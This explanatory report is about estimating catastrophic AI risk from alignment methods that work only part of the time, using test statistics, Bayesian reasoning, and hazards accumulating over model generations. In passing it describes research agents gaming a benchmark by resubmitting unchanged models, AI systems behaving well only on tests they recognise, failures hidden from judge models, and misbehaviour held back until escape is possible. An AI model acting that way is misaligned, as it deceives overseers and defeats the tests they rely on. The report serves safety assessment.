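# Judging catastrophic risk when alignment methods work only part of the time

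## What it means for an alignment method to work part of the time

An alignment method is any technique meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers intend. Such methods are needed because developers train a large language model on a great deal of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the training can instil habits that nobody intended. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several answers from the model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes such answers more probable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reviews this method and six others. In one, an AI system gives the feedback, following a written list of principles. In another, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. With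 interpretability methods, engineers look inside the network for the pattern of activity that accompanies a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it directly.

Alignment methods have failure modes, which are conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing. Human feedback, for instance, can fail when raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. So the practical question is usually how often, or with what probability, a method works.

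Counting an alignment method's failures requires a standard fixed in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment from outcomes, because a system that does what its developers intend can cause harm by accident, and one that does not may happen to cause none. Großmann also doubts that human values provide a fixed standard, because they conflict and change. This problem seems smaller for catastrophe, because people who disagree about most things can agree that they do not want to lose control of AI permanently. Großmann responds that nobody can list the routes to catastrophe beforehand, which is a fair point about prediction but does not undermine the standard.

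In this assessment, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or human extinction caused by AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly separates extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment from terrible disasters that leave people able to recover. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any acute disaster, and even amid material prosperity, if people handed over decisions until they had no realistic way to take them back. A failed alignment method is one step towards catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step (the first failure, its spread, the failure of the barriers, the loss of any chance to recover) needs its own evidence.

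### Four things that "80%" can mean

Suppose a developer trains an assistant, gives it a million tasks, and announces that its alignment method works 80% of the time.

The developer may mean that the system does what it should in 80% of its actions. Then the million tasks produce about 200,000 failures. If the tasks are invoices, the failures are expensive, but somebody will notice them quickly and can repair them. If a single task could do irreparable damage, 200,000 failures are far too many, and even 20 might be. Whether a failure rate is tolerable therefore depends on the worst that one failed action can do. Großmann argues that even very small failure rates yield many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that a failure can multiply if a system copies itself. Großmann also accepts that imperfect behaviour is acceptable in many applications.

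The 80% may instead count training runs. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different system. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models that differed only in their seeds, then taught each one a new kind of geometry question about cities. On questions that combined cities from two groups that this second round of training had kept separate, the models' best accuracies ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. The usual measures did little to predict which models would fail. After initial training, all 278 were within a 5% band on the standard measure of error, and the models that failed on unfamiliar questions did as well on familiar ones as the models that succeeded.

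That was a synthetic task with no bearing on human intentions, but the same thing happens in alignment training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for dangerous advice while trying to confine the bad behaviour to a specially labelled context. Only one of their collections of preparatory training texts succeeded with every seed. With each of the others, and with the standard technique used for comparison, the behaviour appeared outside that context for at least one seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already reported language models from identical training pipelines that relied on different shortcuts. The assistant's developer trains it once and uses the result for all million tasks, so there is an 80% chance that every office that bought it has a sound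 system and a 20% chance that every one has a flawed system.

An alignment method that works in 80% of training runs is different from one that a developer is 80% sure works at all. Both give a single system an 80% chance of being sound, but the odds differ when the developer trains five. If each run independently has an 80% chance of success, the probability that at least one system is sound is 99.97%, and the probability that all five are sound is only 33%. If the doubt is about the method itself, both probabilities are 80%, because a mistaken method fails in all five systems for the same reason. In that case, only better evidence about the method helps, because more runs would repeat the same mistake.

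The last possibility is that the system has 80% of the intended values. The shortfall is then certain rather than a matter of chance, and the outcome depends on which values are missing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. The system values three of the settings exactly as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth setting makes the trains collide, and people value it at 0 while the system values it at 1. The system agrees with people on 75% of the settings, but it will choose the collision if it has enough power over the switches.

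The railway example was chosen to make the point, and real gaps can be milder, but they do occur. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested a family of methods that generally reduced some bad traits, such as gaming the measure of success, while increasing sycophancy. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that alignment need not be perfect for an excellent outcome, but denies that mostly aligned systems would bring mostly acceptable outcomes. The railway example shows how such systems could fail to do so, but not how often they would.

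### Frequency, credence and four other ideas

The figures for actions and for training runs are frequencies, or shares of trials that somebody could in principle count. A method's success rate is the share of trials in which it did what it was meant to do. Being 80% sure is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that a claim is true. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. That figure is a credence, because we have no set of past worlds in which to count how often things went badly.

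The computer scientist John Rushby uses a coin to explain the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Even someone who knew the coin's exact chance of landing heads could not predict the next toss. Engineers call this randomness aleatory uncertainty. Someone who has just been handed the coin also does not know that chance, but can learn about it by tossing the coin or looking into how it was made. Engineers call this ignorance epistemic uncertainty. More data reduce only epistemic uncertainty, according to the review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026).

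Someone who knows the chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, should have a credence equal to that chance, a link that *It's all in your head* (2026) traces to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Someone who does not know the chance has to average over the possibilities. For example, if an assessor has 80% credence that a method never fails and 20% credence that it fails in one action out of ten, their credence that the next action will fail is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. A method known to fail in 2% of actions gives the same figure for the next action. But over 100 actions, if each fails or succeeds independently at the method's true rate, the method with the known rate has a 13% chance of no failures, while the uncertain method has an 80% chance. An assessor who reports only "2%" leaves out this difference, which matters more than the figure itself.

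Reliability engineers have long distinguished the claim that a system rarely fails from the claim that it probably has no faults at all. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a safety system that combines a conventional part, for which engineers claim only a low rate of failure, with a very simple part, for which they claim a good chance of having no faults. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines perfection in this sense as never failing in a specific operating environment. Being 80% sure that an alignment method works is a claim of the second kind. However, it lacks the usual support, because engineers reserve such claims for software simple enough to analyse thoroughly, and a large neural network is too complex for that.

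Any of these probabilities can change with the circumstances. Suppose one request in 100 concerns programming, and a model fails on half of those requests and on no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, but its conditional probability of failure, given a programming request, is 50%. A test that leaves out programming would show no failures. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a real case of this pattern. Researchers trained models on insecure computer code, which made them misbehave broadly, and then on examples of good behaviour. Standard tests showed less and less misbehaviour, but a cue reminiscent of the code still triggered it. A success rate can also depend on small details of training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that changing 2% of the later training examples cut a model's rule-following from 90% to 13%.

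Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities only if they are independent. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is 0.1, and using all ten is no safer than using one.

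Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A gamble with an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 8 − 10 = −2, so it loses on average even though it usually succeeds. If the possible loss were 30, the expected value would be +2.

The risk of a catastrophe over time depends on the hazard, the chance that one happens in a given period if none has happened before. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within two years is 1% plus 1% of the remaining 99%, or 1.99%.

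### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer has built a highly capable AI system and aligned it with a single training method. Testers ran 1,000 tests on the system and found no failures. Assessors have studied those tests and whatever else they know about the method, and they are 80% confident that it will hold in real use, meaning that the system will keep pursuing what its developers intend in the situations it encounters there. The developer has to decide whether to deploy the system widely.

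Assessors can consistently hold a 20% doubt about a method with a perfect test record, because the record is a frequency and the doubt is a credence. On the reading in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for how to argue that a system is dependable, the record establishes only that the system met 1,000 demands in a row without failing and that the testers observed no other failures. Inferring reliability from this requires random tests that follow the operational profile, the mix of situations in which people will really use the system, and nobody yet knows that mix for a new and highly capable system. A flaw that showed up in one action out of ten would almost certainly have appeared within 1,000 tests, so the remaining doubt is mostly about flaws that are very rare or that appear only where the testers did not look. The 20% is also the assessors' credence that the method fails, which is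 not yet a probability of catastrophe.

To get from test results to an estimate of catastrophic risk, and then to a decision, the assessors must answer several questions in order. How much can they infer from 1,000 clean tests about failure in real use? How does the risk grow as people use the system for longer and the developer trains more capable successors? What other safeguards would catch a failure of the method, and could the same cause make them fail too? If a failure got past them, could people still correct it? What probability of catastrophe do these answers give when combined, and is it low enough, given the benefits of wide use and the harm a catastrophe would do? If not, would waiting for a better method reduce the risk enough to justify the delay?

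## What test results show about the chance of failure

A system that fails rarely can still pass 1,000 tests, so the clean record in the invented example leaves open a range of failure rates. Suppose that the system fails each test with the same probability p and that the tests are independent. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less probable a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians put the upper bound at the p that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

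(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when n independent tests produce no failures. For 1,000 tests the bound is 0.3%, and a system that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

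The 95% means that someone who applied the rule to many systems would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that this particular system fails less than 0.3% of the time. A single failure among the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.47%. The bound also falls slowly, since reaching one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

Similar tests provide less evidence than independent ones. If the developer's 1,000 tests were ten rewordings each of 100 scenarios, and the system always treated the ten rewordings alike, the testers would have only 100 independent results and an upper bound of 3% on the chance of failure.

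### Adding what the assessors already believe

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which spreads their credence over the possible failure rates, and then shifts credence towards the rates that make the test results more probable. If they start with equal credence in every rate from 0 to 1 (a flat prior), then after 1,000 tests without a failure they will have 95% credence that the rate is below 0.3%. The rule of three gives almost the same number, but this result is a credence about the particular system tested. It depends on the flat prior, though, which few people would hold about a real system.

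The prior matters most for rare flaws. Suppose an assessor has 50% credence that a system never fails and 50% credence that it has a flaw that appears in 1% of uses. A system with that flaw would pass all 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record almost rules out the flaw. If the flaw instead appears in one use out of 10,000, a flawed system would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, and a clean record lowers the assessor's credence in the flaw only from 50% to 47.5%.

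Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior, so Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and other reliability engineers developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method searches all the priors consistent with those beliefs and reports the most unfavourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) generalises this approach.

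Suppose that before testing, an assessor can justify only 50% confidence that a system never fails, and the system then passes 1,000 tests. For the next use, the worst case is that the other 50% falls on a flaw that causes a failure about once in 780 uses. A more common flaw would probably have appeared in the tests, and a rarer one would be less likely to affect the next use. The chance that the next use fails is then about 0.028%, or one in 3,600. For the next million uses, the worst case is a much rarer flaw, which causes a failure about once in 130,000 uses. It would almost certainly stay hidden in 1,000 tests and almost certainly cause a failure within the million uses. The assessor can then claim a chance of a million uses without failure that is barely higher than the 50% they could have claimed without any tests.

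A test record that is strong evidence about the next use can be almost worthless as evidence about a long deployment. More generally, Salako and Muhammad point out that no prior is conservative for every claim. They also report that small departures from independence between tests can change the results significantly.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because regulators wanted catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar standard. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about ten billion hours before it fails. Seeing one failure would take more than 1.1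 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance and watches a program run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is 50%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure must therefore first watch the program run that long without one. Someone who wants a median of a million hours before failure but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing starts. Counting tests instead of hours gives the same answer. With a flat prior, 1,000 clean tests give a 50% chance that the next 1,000 uses will also be clean.

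When developers find and repair faults, the frequent ones show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can put an upper limit on the harm it might do. The 2021 guidance *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software. By that standard, a developer who retrains a model after finding a failure cannot simply add the old failure-free tests to the new ones.

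AI systems are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because developers can run many copies quickly. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives only one input a day in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same target falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Such accelerated testing might suit an AI system that faced only a handful of dangerous decisions, provided the testers could reproduce those decisions faithfully and recognise a bad answer. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

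The other option is to have good reasons for confidence before testing begins. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, found that such reasons could bring substantial advantages for self-driving cars, where road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles. This works only if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. Machine learning rules out most of the established ways to justify that expectation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), so assessors have to rely more on testing for neural networks than for ordinary software.

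### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

A single pass or fail result doesn't show how likely a model is to fail. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A model may pass a single test on each of two queries even if the elicitation probability of a dangerous answer is one in 1,000 for the first query and one in a billion for the second.

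Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each query in a small test set and look at the highest values. The highest value is likely to rise as people send more queries, and the researchers found that it rises in a regular pattern. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the number of queries it would typically take to meet a score that high. By extending the line, they can use 1,000 queries to estimate the highest probability a developer should expect among 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect the line to stay straight.

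To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how readily several Claude models would give instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the combinations they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

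These results are good enough to warn a developer of a problem that testing has not yet revealed, but a probability that may be wrong by a factor of ten is a weak basis for calculating risk. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because measuring every possible dangerous answer would have taken far more computation. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to deployments a thousand times larger than the test set. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, so the experiments do not show what happens when users start asking for something new.

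In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer and matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected harmful answers from it, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. An answer that the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely to give as the original counted for one thousandth.

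Their measurements show that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a model's safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. The probability of a harmful answer also depended on the exact wording. For another model, Phi-4, it was about one in a million for one request and 19% for a rewording with much the same meaning.

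Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, which would usually put versions of the same request in both groups, so this was easier than predicting what real users will ask.

The newest work, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), studies rare prompts rather than rare answers. To estimate the probability of a severe behaviour, the researchers find prompts that produce a mildly bad response, search near those for worse ones, and multiply the probabilities of passing each stage. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the final probability is one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long answers. But they generate their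 prompts from an artificial distribution, and they say the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

All three methods assume that common, mild behaviour can be used to predict rare, severe behaviour. That seems reasonable for a model that occasionally gives a dangerous answer, but much less so for a system that would misbehave only if it had a real opportunity to escape control. Such a system's elicitation probability could be close to zero in every test, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

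### A measured partial success

Alignment training usually reduces failures without eliminating them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports such reductions for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested them on a small open model, training it for about half an hour each time. They continued until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

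The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raised good behavior from 60% of cases to 70% closed a quarter of the gap. A method had to improve every benchmark to get a combined score above zero, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

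Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden for each failure, because the agents could have found methods that worked only on the benchmarks they could see. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every failure in longer conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour. The improvements were often modest. In two runs on flattery, the complete set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

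In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment in Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. These scores come from scenarios meant to provoke trouble. They don't measure the probability that a model is aligned or how often it misbehaves in ordinary conversations.

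Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by luck. Repeated testing can produce a perfect record in the same way. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but if someone runs the whole set 20 times, the chance of at least one clean run is 64%. The rule of three therefore applies only if the testers report every run or decide in advance which one will count.

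Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about honest mistakes. They argue that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check, so automated research could produce convincing evidence of safety that contains a serious error neither people nor agents notice. This objection is fairly strong against using Chen and colleagues' experiments as evidence that a method will prevent a catastrophe, though it is weaker against the experiments themselves, which deliberately stick to failures with good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues call their tests proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

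### Recognised tests and unfamiliar uses

The rule of three assumes that the system is as likely to fail in a test as in real use. A system that can tell when it is being tested may break this assumption. For this reason, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased test recognition in their larger models and in the early version of Opus. Rejecting these methods stops training from making the problem worse, but it does not remove any ability the model already has to recognize tests.

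The bound can be much weaker if the system recognises some of the tests. Suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of them. Only 100 of the developer's 1,000 clean tests could then have revealed a flaw, so the bound on the failure rate in situations that the system takes to be real rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the system recognises every test, there is no bound, however many tests the developer runs. It is therefore worth making tests more realistic. Reducing recognition from 90% to 50% would raise the number of informative tests from 100 to 500, as much as running five times as many of the original tests. However, the developer usually does not know what share of the tests the system recognised.

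Real use can differ from the tests even if the system does nothing to cause the difference. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no single reliability, because the same program can fail rarely at one site and often at another. If the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real uses, as in the earlier example of programming requests, the system might fail on every request of that kind. The bound on its overall failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million uses. More tests of the kinds already covered could not bring the bound below 1%.

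For an AI system, 1% may be optimistic. People find new uses for a capable model after its release, and those who want to misuse it change their requests until something works. The unfamiliar uses may also be the most dangerous, since no responsible tester will give an untried system real control of something it could use to do irreparable harm.

Finally, test results include only the failures that a person or model notices. Angell and colleagues used another model to judge the answers in their experiments, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge misses. If a judge catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If it misses every failure of the kind that matters most, the tests provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

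### Where the 80% comes from

In the invented example, the 1,000 clean tests can support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in situations like those tested. The assessors can't calculate their 80% credence that the method will carry over to real use from the tests alone, because they also have to judge whether the system recognised that it was being tested, how far real use will differ from the tests, and whether the judges could have missed something.

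The tests can still contribute to the judgement. Suppose that before testing, the assessors put the odds that the method would hold in real use at 2:1, a credence of 67%. They also thought that a method that would hold was certain to pass the tests, and that one that would fail had a 50% chance of passing. If the method passes every test, the odds double to 4:1 and their credence rises to 80%. Another 1,000 tests of the same kind would hardly change that credence, because they would probably miss the same flaws. The assessors would learn more from tests that the system cannot distinguish from real use, or from a limited release in which people could correct any failure.

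An observer might also look at how the method fared on earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the probability that a development method will succeed again after succeeding n times out of n. If the observer knew nothing about its success rate beforehand, the probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes out of three would give 80%. They consider the formula probably optimistic because it assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, which is generous when the new system is much more capable.

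## How risk adds up over repeated use and successive systems

A widely released AI system repeatedly faces dangerous situations, and its developer will probably train a series of more capable successors. An alignment method has to prevent a catastrophe every time, because no one can recover from one.

Let p be the chance of catastrophe in one trial, such as a month of use or the training of a new system. If p stays the same and the trials are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

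A 1% monthly risk of catastrophe becomes a 70% risk over ten years, because the chance of getting through all 120 months is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Adding the monthly risks would give an impossible 120%, because it ignores the fact that a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none has happened earlier. Addition is a good approximation while the total is small. Over one year, it gives 12%, close to the exact risk of 11.4%.

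Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express this kind of risk as a control half-life, the time after which the chance of still having control has fallen to 50%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives the number of trials, and multiplying by the interval τ between trials gives the time:

half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a month, the chance of having avoided one falls to half after 69 months, or a little under six years. For a small risk p per trial, this half-life is about 0.69/p trials, so halving the risk roughly doubles the half-life. Halving the frequency of trials also doubles the half-life in years, and Engels and colleagues think good policy could reduce that frequency significantly.

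Faster development raises the cumulative risk because it fits more AI generations, each of which could fail, into the same period. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models failures that harm people who depend on AI, and assumes that the probability of failure is independent and the same for each AI generation. If that probability is 1%, the cumulative risk passes 12% once 13 AI generations fit into one human generation. At 0.2%, reaching the same risk takes 64 AI generations.

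There is some evidence of a constant hazard in ordinary AI failures. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard roughly explained how AI agents' success fell as software and research tasks got longer. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord suggests that success falls with length because long tasks consist of many steps and the agents were bad at recovering from an early mistake. These were harmless benchmark failures, so we can't use them to estimate the size of a catastrophic hazard, but they illustrate why risk builds up when one uncorrected error is enough to ruin everything.

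Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe by repeating the trial. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that scientists might need a thousand opportunities and at least ten bad outcomes to measure a 1% chance precisely. The p in these formulas is therefore a credence based on indirect evidence, and the reasons for that credence affect how the risk should accumulate.

### Risk from waiting and risk from change

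Some risks grow with time and others with the number of changes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows the longer people remain in a dangerous condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a dangerous change, and generally does not depend on how long the change takes. Keeping a possibly flawed AI system in use creates a state risk, while training a more capable one creates a step risk.

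Suppose using a developer's systems carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month, and introducing each new generation adds a one-off risk of 2%. With a new generation every year, the total risk over ten years is 28%. With one every two years, it is 20%. But if the developer will train ten generations either way, the slower schedule takes twenty years and the total risk rises to 36%, because the monthly risk accumulates for twice as long. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk of reaching the tenth generation only if the extra time makes the systems in use, or the introduction of new ones, safer. The pacing models discussed later assume that it does.

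The two kinds of hazard can also be hard to separate. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step, but it created a state hazard that has lasted for decades. A new AI system could also create a state hazard if it remained in use with an undetected flaw.

### What an 80% chance means over five generations

Suppose a developer expects to train five generations of systems with the same alignment method and estimates that it has an 80% chance of working in each. The chance that it works in all five depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

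In the earlier example of five training runs, the chance that all five succeed is 33% if each run has an independent 80% chance of success. That model is reasonable if the main danger is bad luck in training. If the 80% is instead credence that the method works for systems of this kind, the chance of five successes is still 80%, because all five runs depend on the same fact.

The method might instead have a fixed success rate that nobody knows. Assessors can describe their uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which spreads credence over the rates between 0 and 1. Beta(8, 2) is the distribution an assessor would reach by starting with a flat prior and then seeing seven successes and one failure. Its average is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. Each further success adds one to the first number, which raises the average to 9/11, then 10/12, and so on. The chance of five successes in a row is

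8/10 × 9/11 × 10/12 × 11/13 × 12/14 = 40%

This is higher than 33% because success in the first generation is evidence that the rate is high, which makes success in the next generation more likely.

| What the 80% describes | Chance that 5 generations all succeed | Chance that 20 all succeed | Chance for the next generation after 5 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 33% | 1% | 80% |
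| An unknown fixed rate, Beta(8, 2) | 40% | 9% | 87% |
| A single fact | 80% | 80% | 100% |

If an assessor knows that each generation has an independent 80% chance of success, five successes don't change the estimate for the sixth. When the rate is fixed but unknown, each success raises the estimate slightly, and after 20 successes the next generation's chance is put at 93%. The 40% in the table already includes this learning, so raising the later chances and multiplying again would count the same successes twice.

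If a single fact determines whether a method works in every generation, one success can settle the question, but only if a method that does not work would certainly have failed by then. Suppose the odds that the method works start at 4:1, and a bad method has a 50% chance of getting through each generation without visible trouble. Each success then doubles the odds, to 8:1 after one generation and 128:1 after five. However, if the method breaks down only in systems above some level of ability, it will succeed in every generation below that level, and those successes will be no evidence about whether it works above it.

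A falling failure rate can also be misleading. The people in Ord's data succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Perhaps people are better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes. But Ord points out that the same curve would appear if each person had a constant hazard and some were more able than others. The less able fail early, so the average hazard among those still going falls even though nobody improves. In the same way, a group of AI systems that have run safely for years may have a low failure rate because the worst ones have already failed.

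Recent work on AI systems that improve themselves gives some reason to doubt that what is true of one generation is true of all of them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement process may relax the criteria by which it accepts changes, so developers must recheck one generation's guarantees for the next. The review cites evidence that alignment can shift over a short series of updates, and treats longer series as an open question. *SAHOO* (2026) tries to measure such shifts with an index that tracks changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution. In tests on three types of task, the framework improved the quality of the results while keeping alignment stable by its own measures. The paper leaves for later work whether the index would catch a system trying to hide a change.

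In the invented example, the developer plans to align five generations with the same method. The assessors' doubts concern recognised tests, unfamiliar uses and failures that the judges missed. These would mostly affect the method wherever the developer used it, so the example continues with the single-fact reading. The method therefore has an 80% chance of holding for all five generations and a 20% chance of failing.

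This is the most favourable of the three readings. If each of the four successors also had a separate 5% chance of a new problem, the 80% would fall to 65%. The example leaves out such problems to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real assessment should include them.

### When long-run survival is possible

If each generation of systems carries the same risk of catastrophe, however small, catastrophe becomes almost certain over enough generations. At 10% per generation, the chance of surviving ten generations is about 35%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 0.5%.

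Now suppose that the hazard starts at 10% and halves with each generation. The chance of surviving for ever is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%

The hazards add up to 20%, and the chance of a catastrophe cannot exceed their sum, so the chance of survival is at least 80%. More generally, if no single hazard is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if the hazards have a finite sum.

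The hazard therefore has to fall fast enough to keep the sum of the hazards finite. If the hazard in generation k is 10% divided by k (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero. But it falls extremely slowly, and the chance of surviving is still 47% after a thousand generations and 24% after a million. For any period that a developer could plan for, the size of the early hazards matters much more than what happens in the limit.

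The same mathematics applies when assessors learn from each success. With the Beta(8, 2) distribution, the chance of failure in the next generation after n successes is 2/(10 + n). This chance keeps falling, but too slowly for its sum over all generations to be finite, so the assessors would grow more confident in the method and still expect it to fail eventually. The single-fact reading leaves an 80% chance of permanent success because it gives 80% credence to a hazard of zero.

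In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) applies this kind of reasoning to existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential, from AI or any other cause. He estimates the risk at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. If it stayed at one in six per century, an existential catastrophe would be more likely than not within four centuries, and humanity would have a 16% chance of avoiding one for ten centuries. Ord calls that level of risk unsustainable and concludes that the dangerous period will probably last at most a few centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or destroy themselves. He thinks they will probably reduce it, since human action causes the greatest risks and can also address them.

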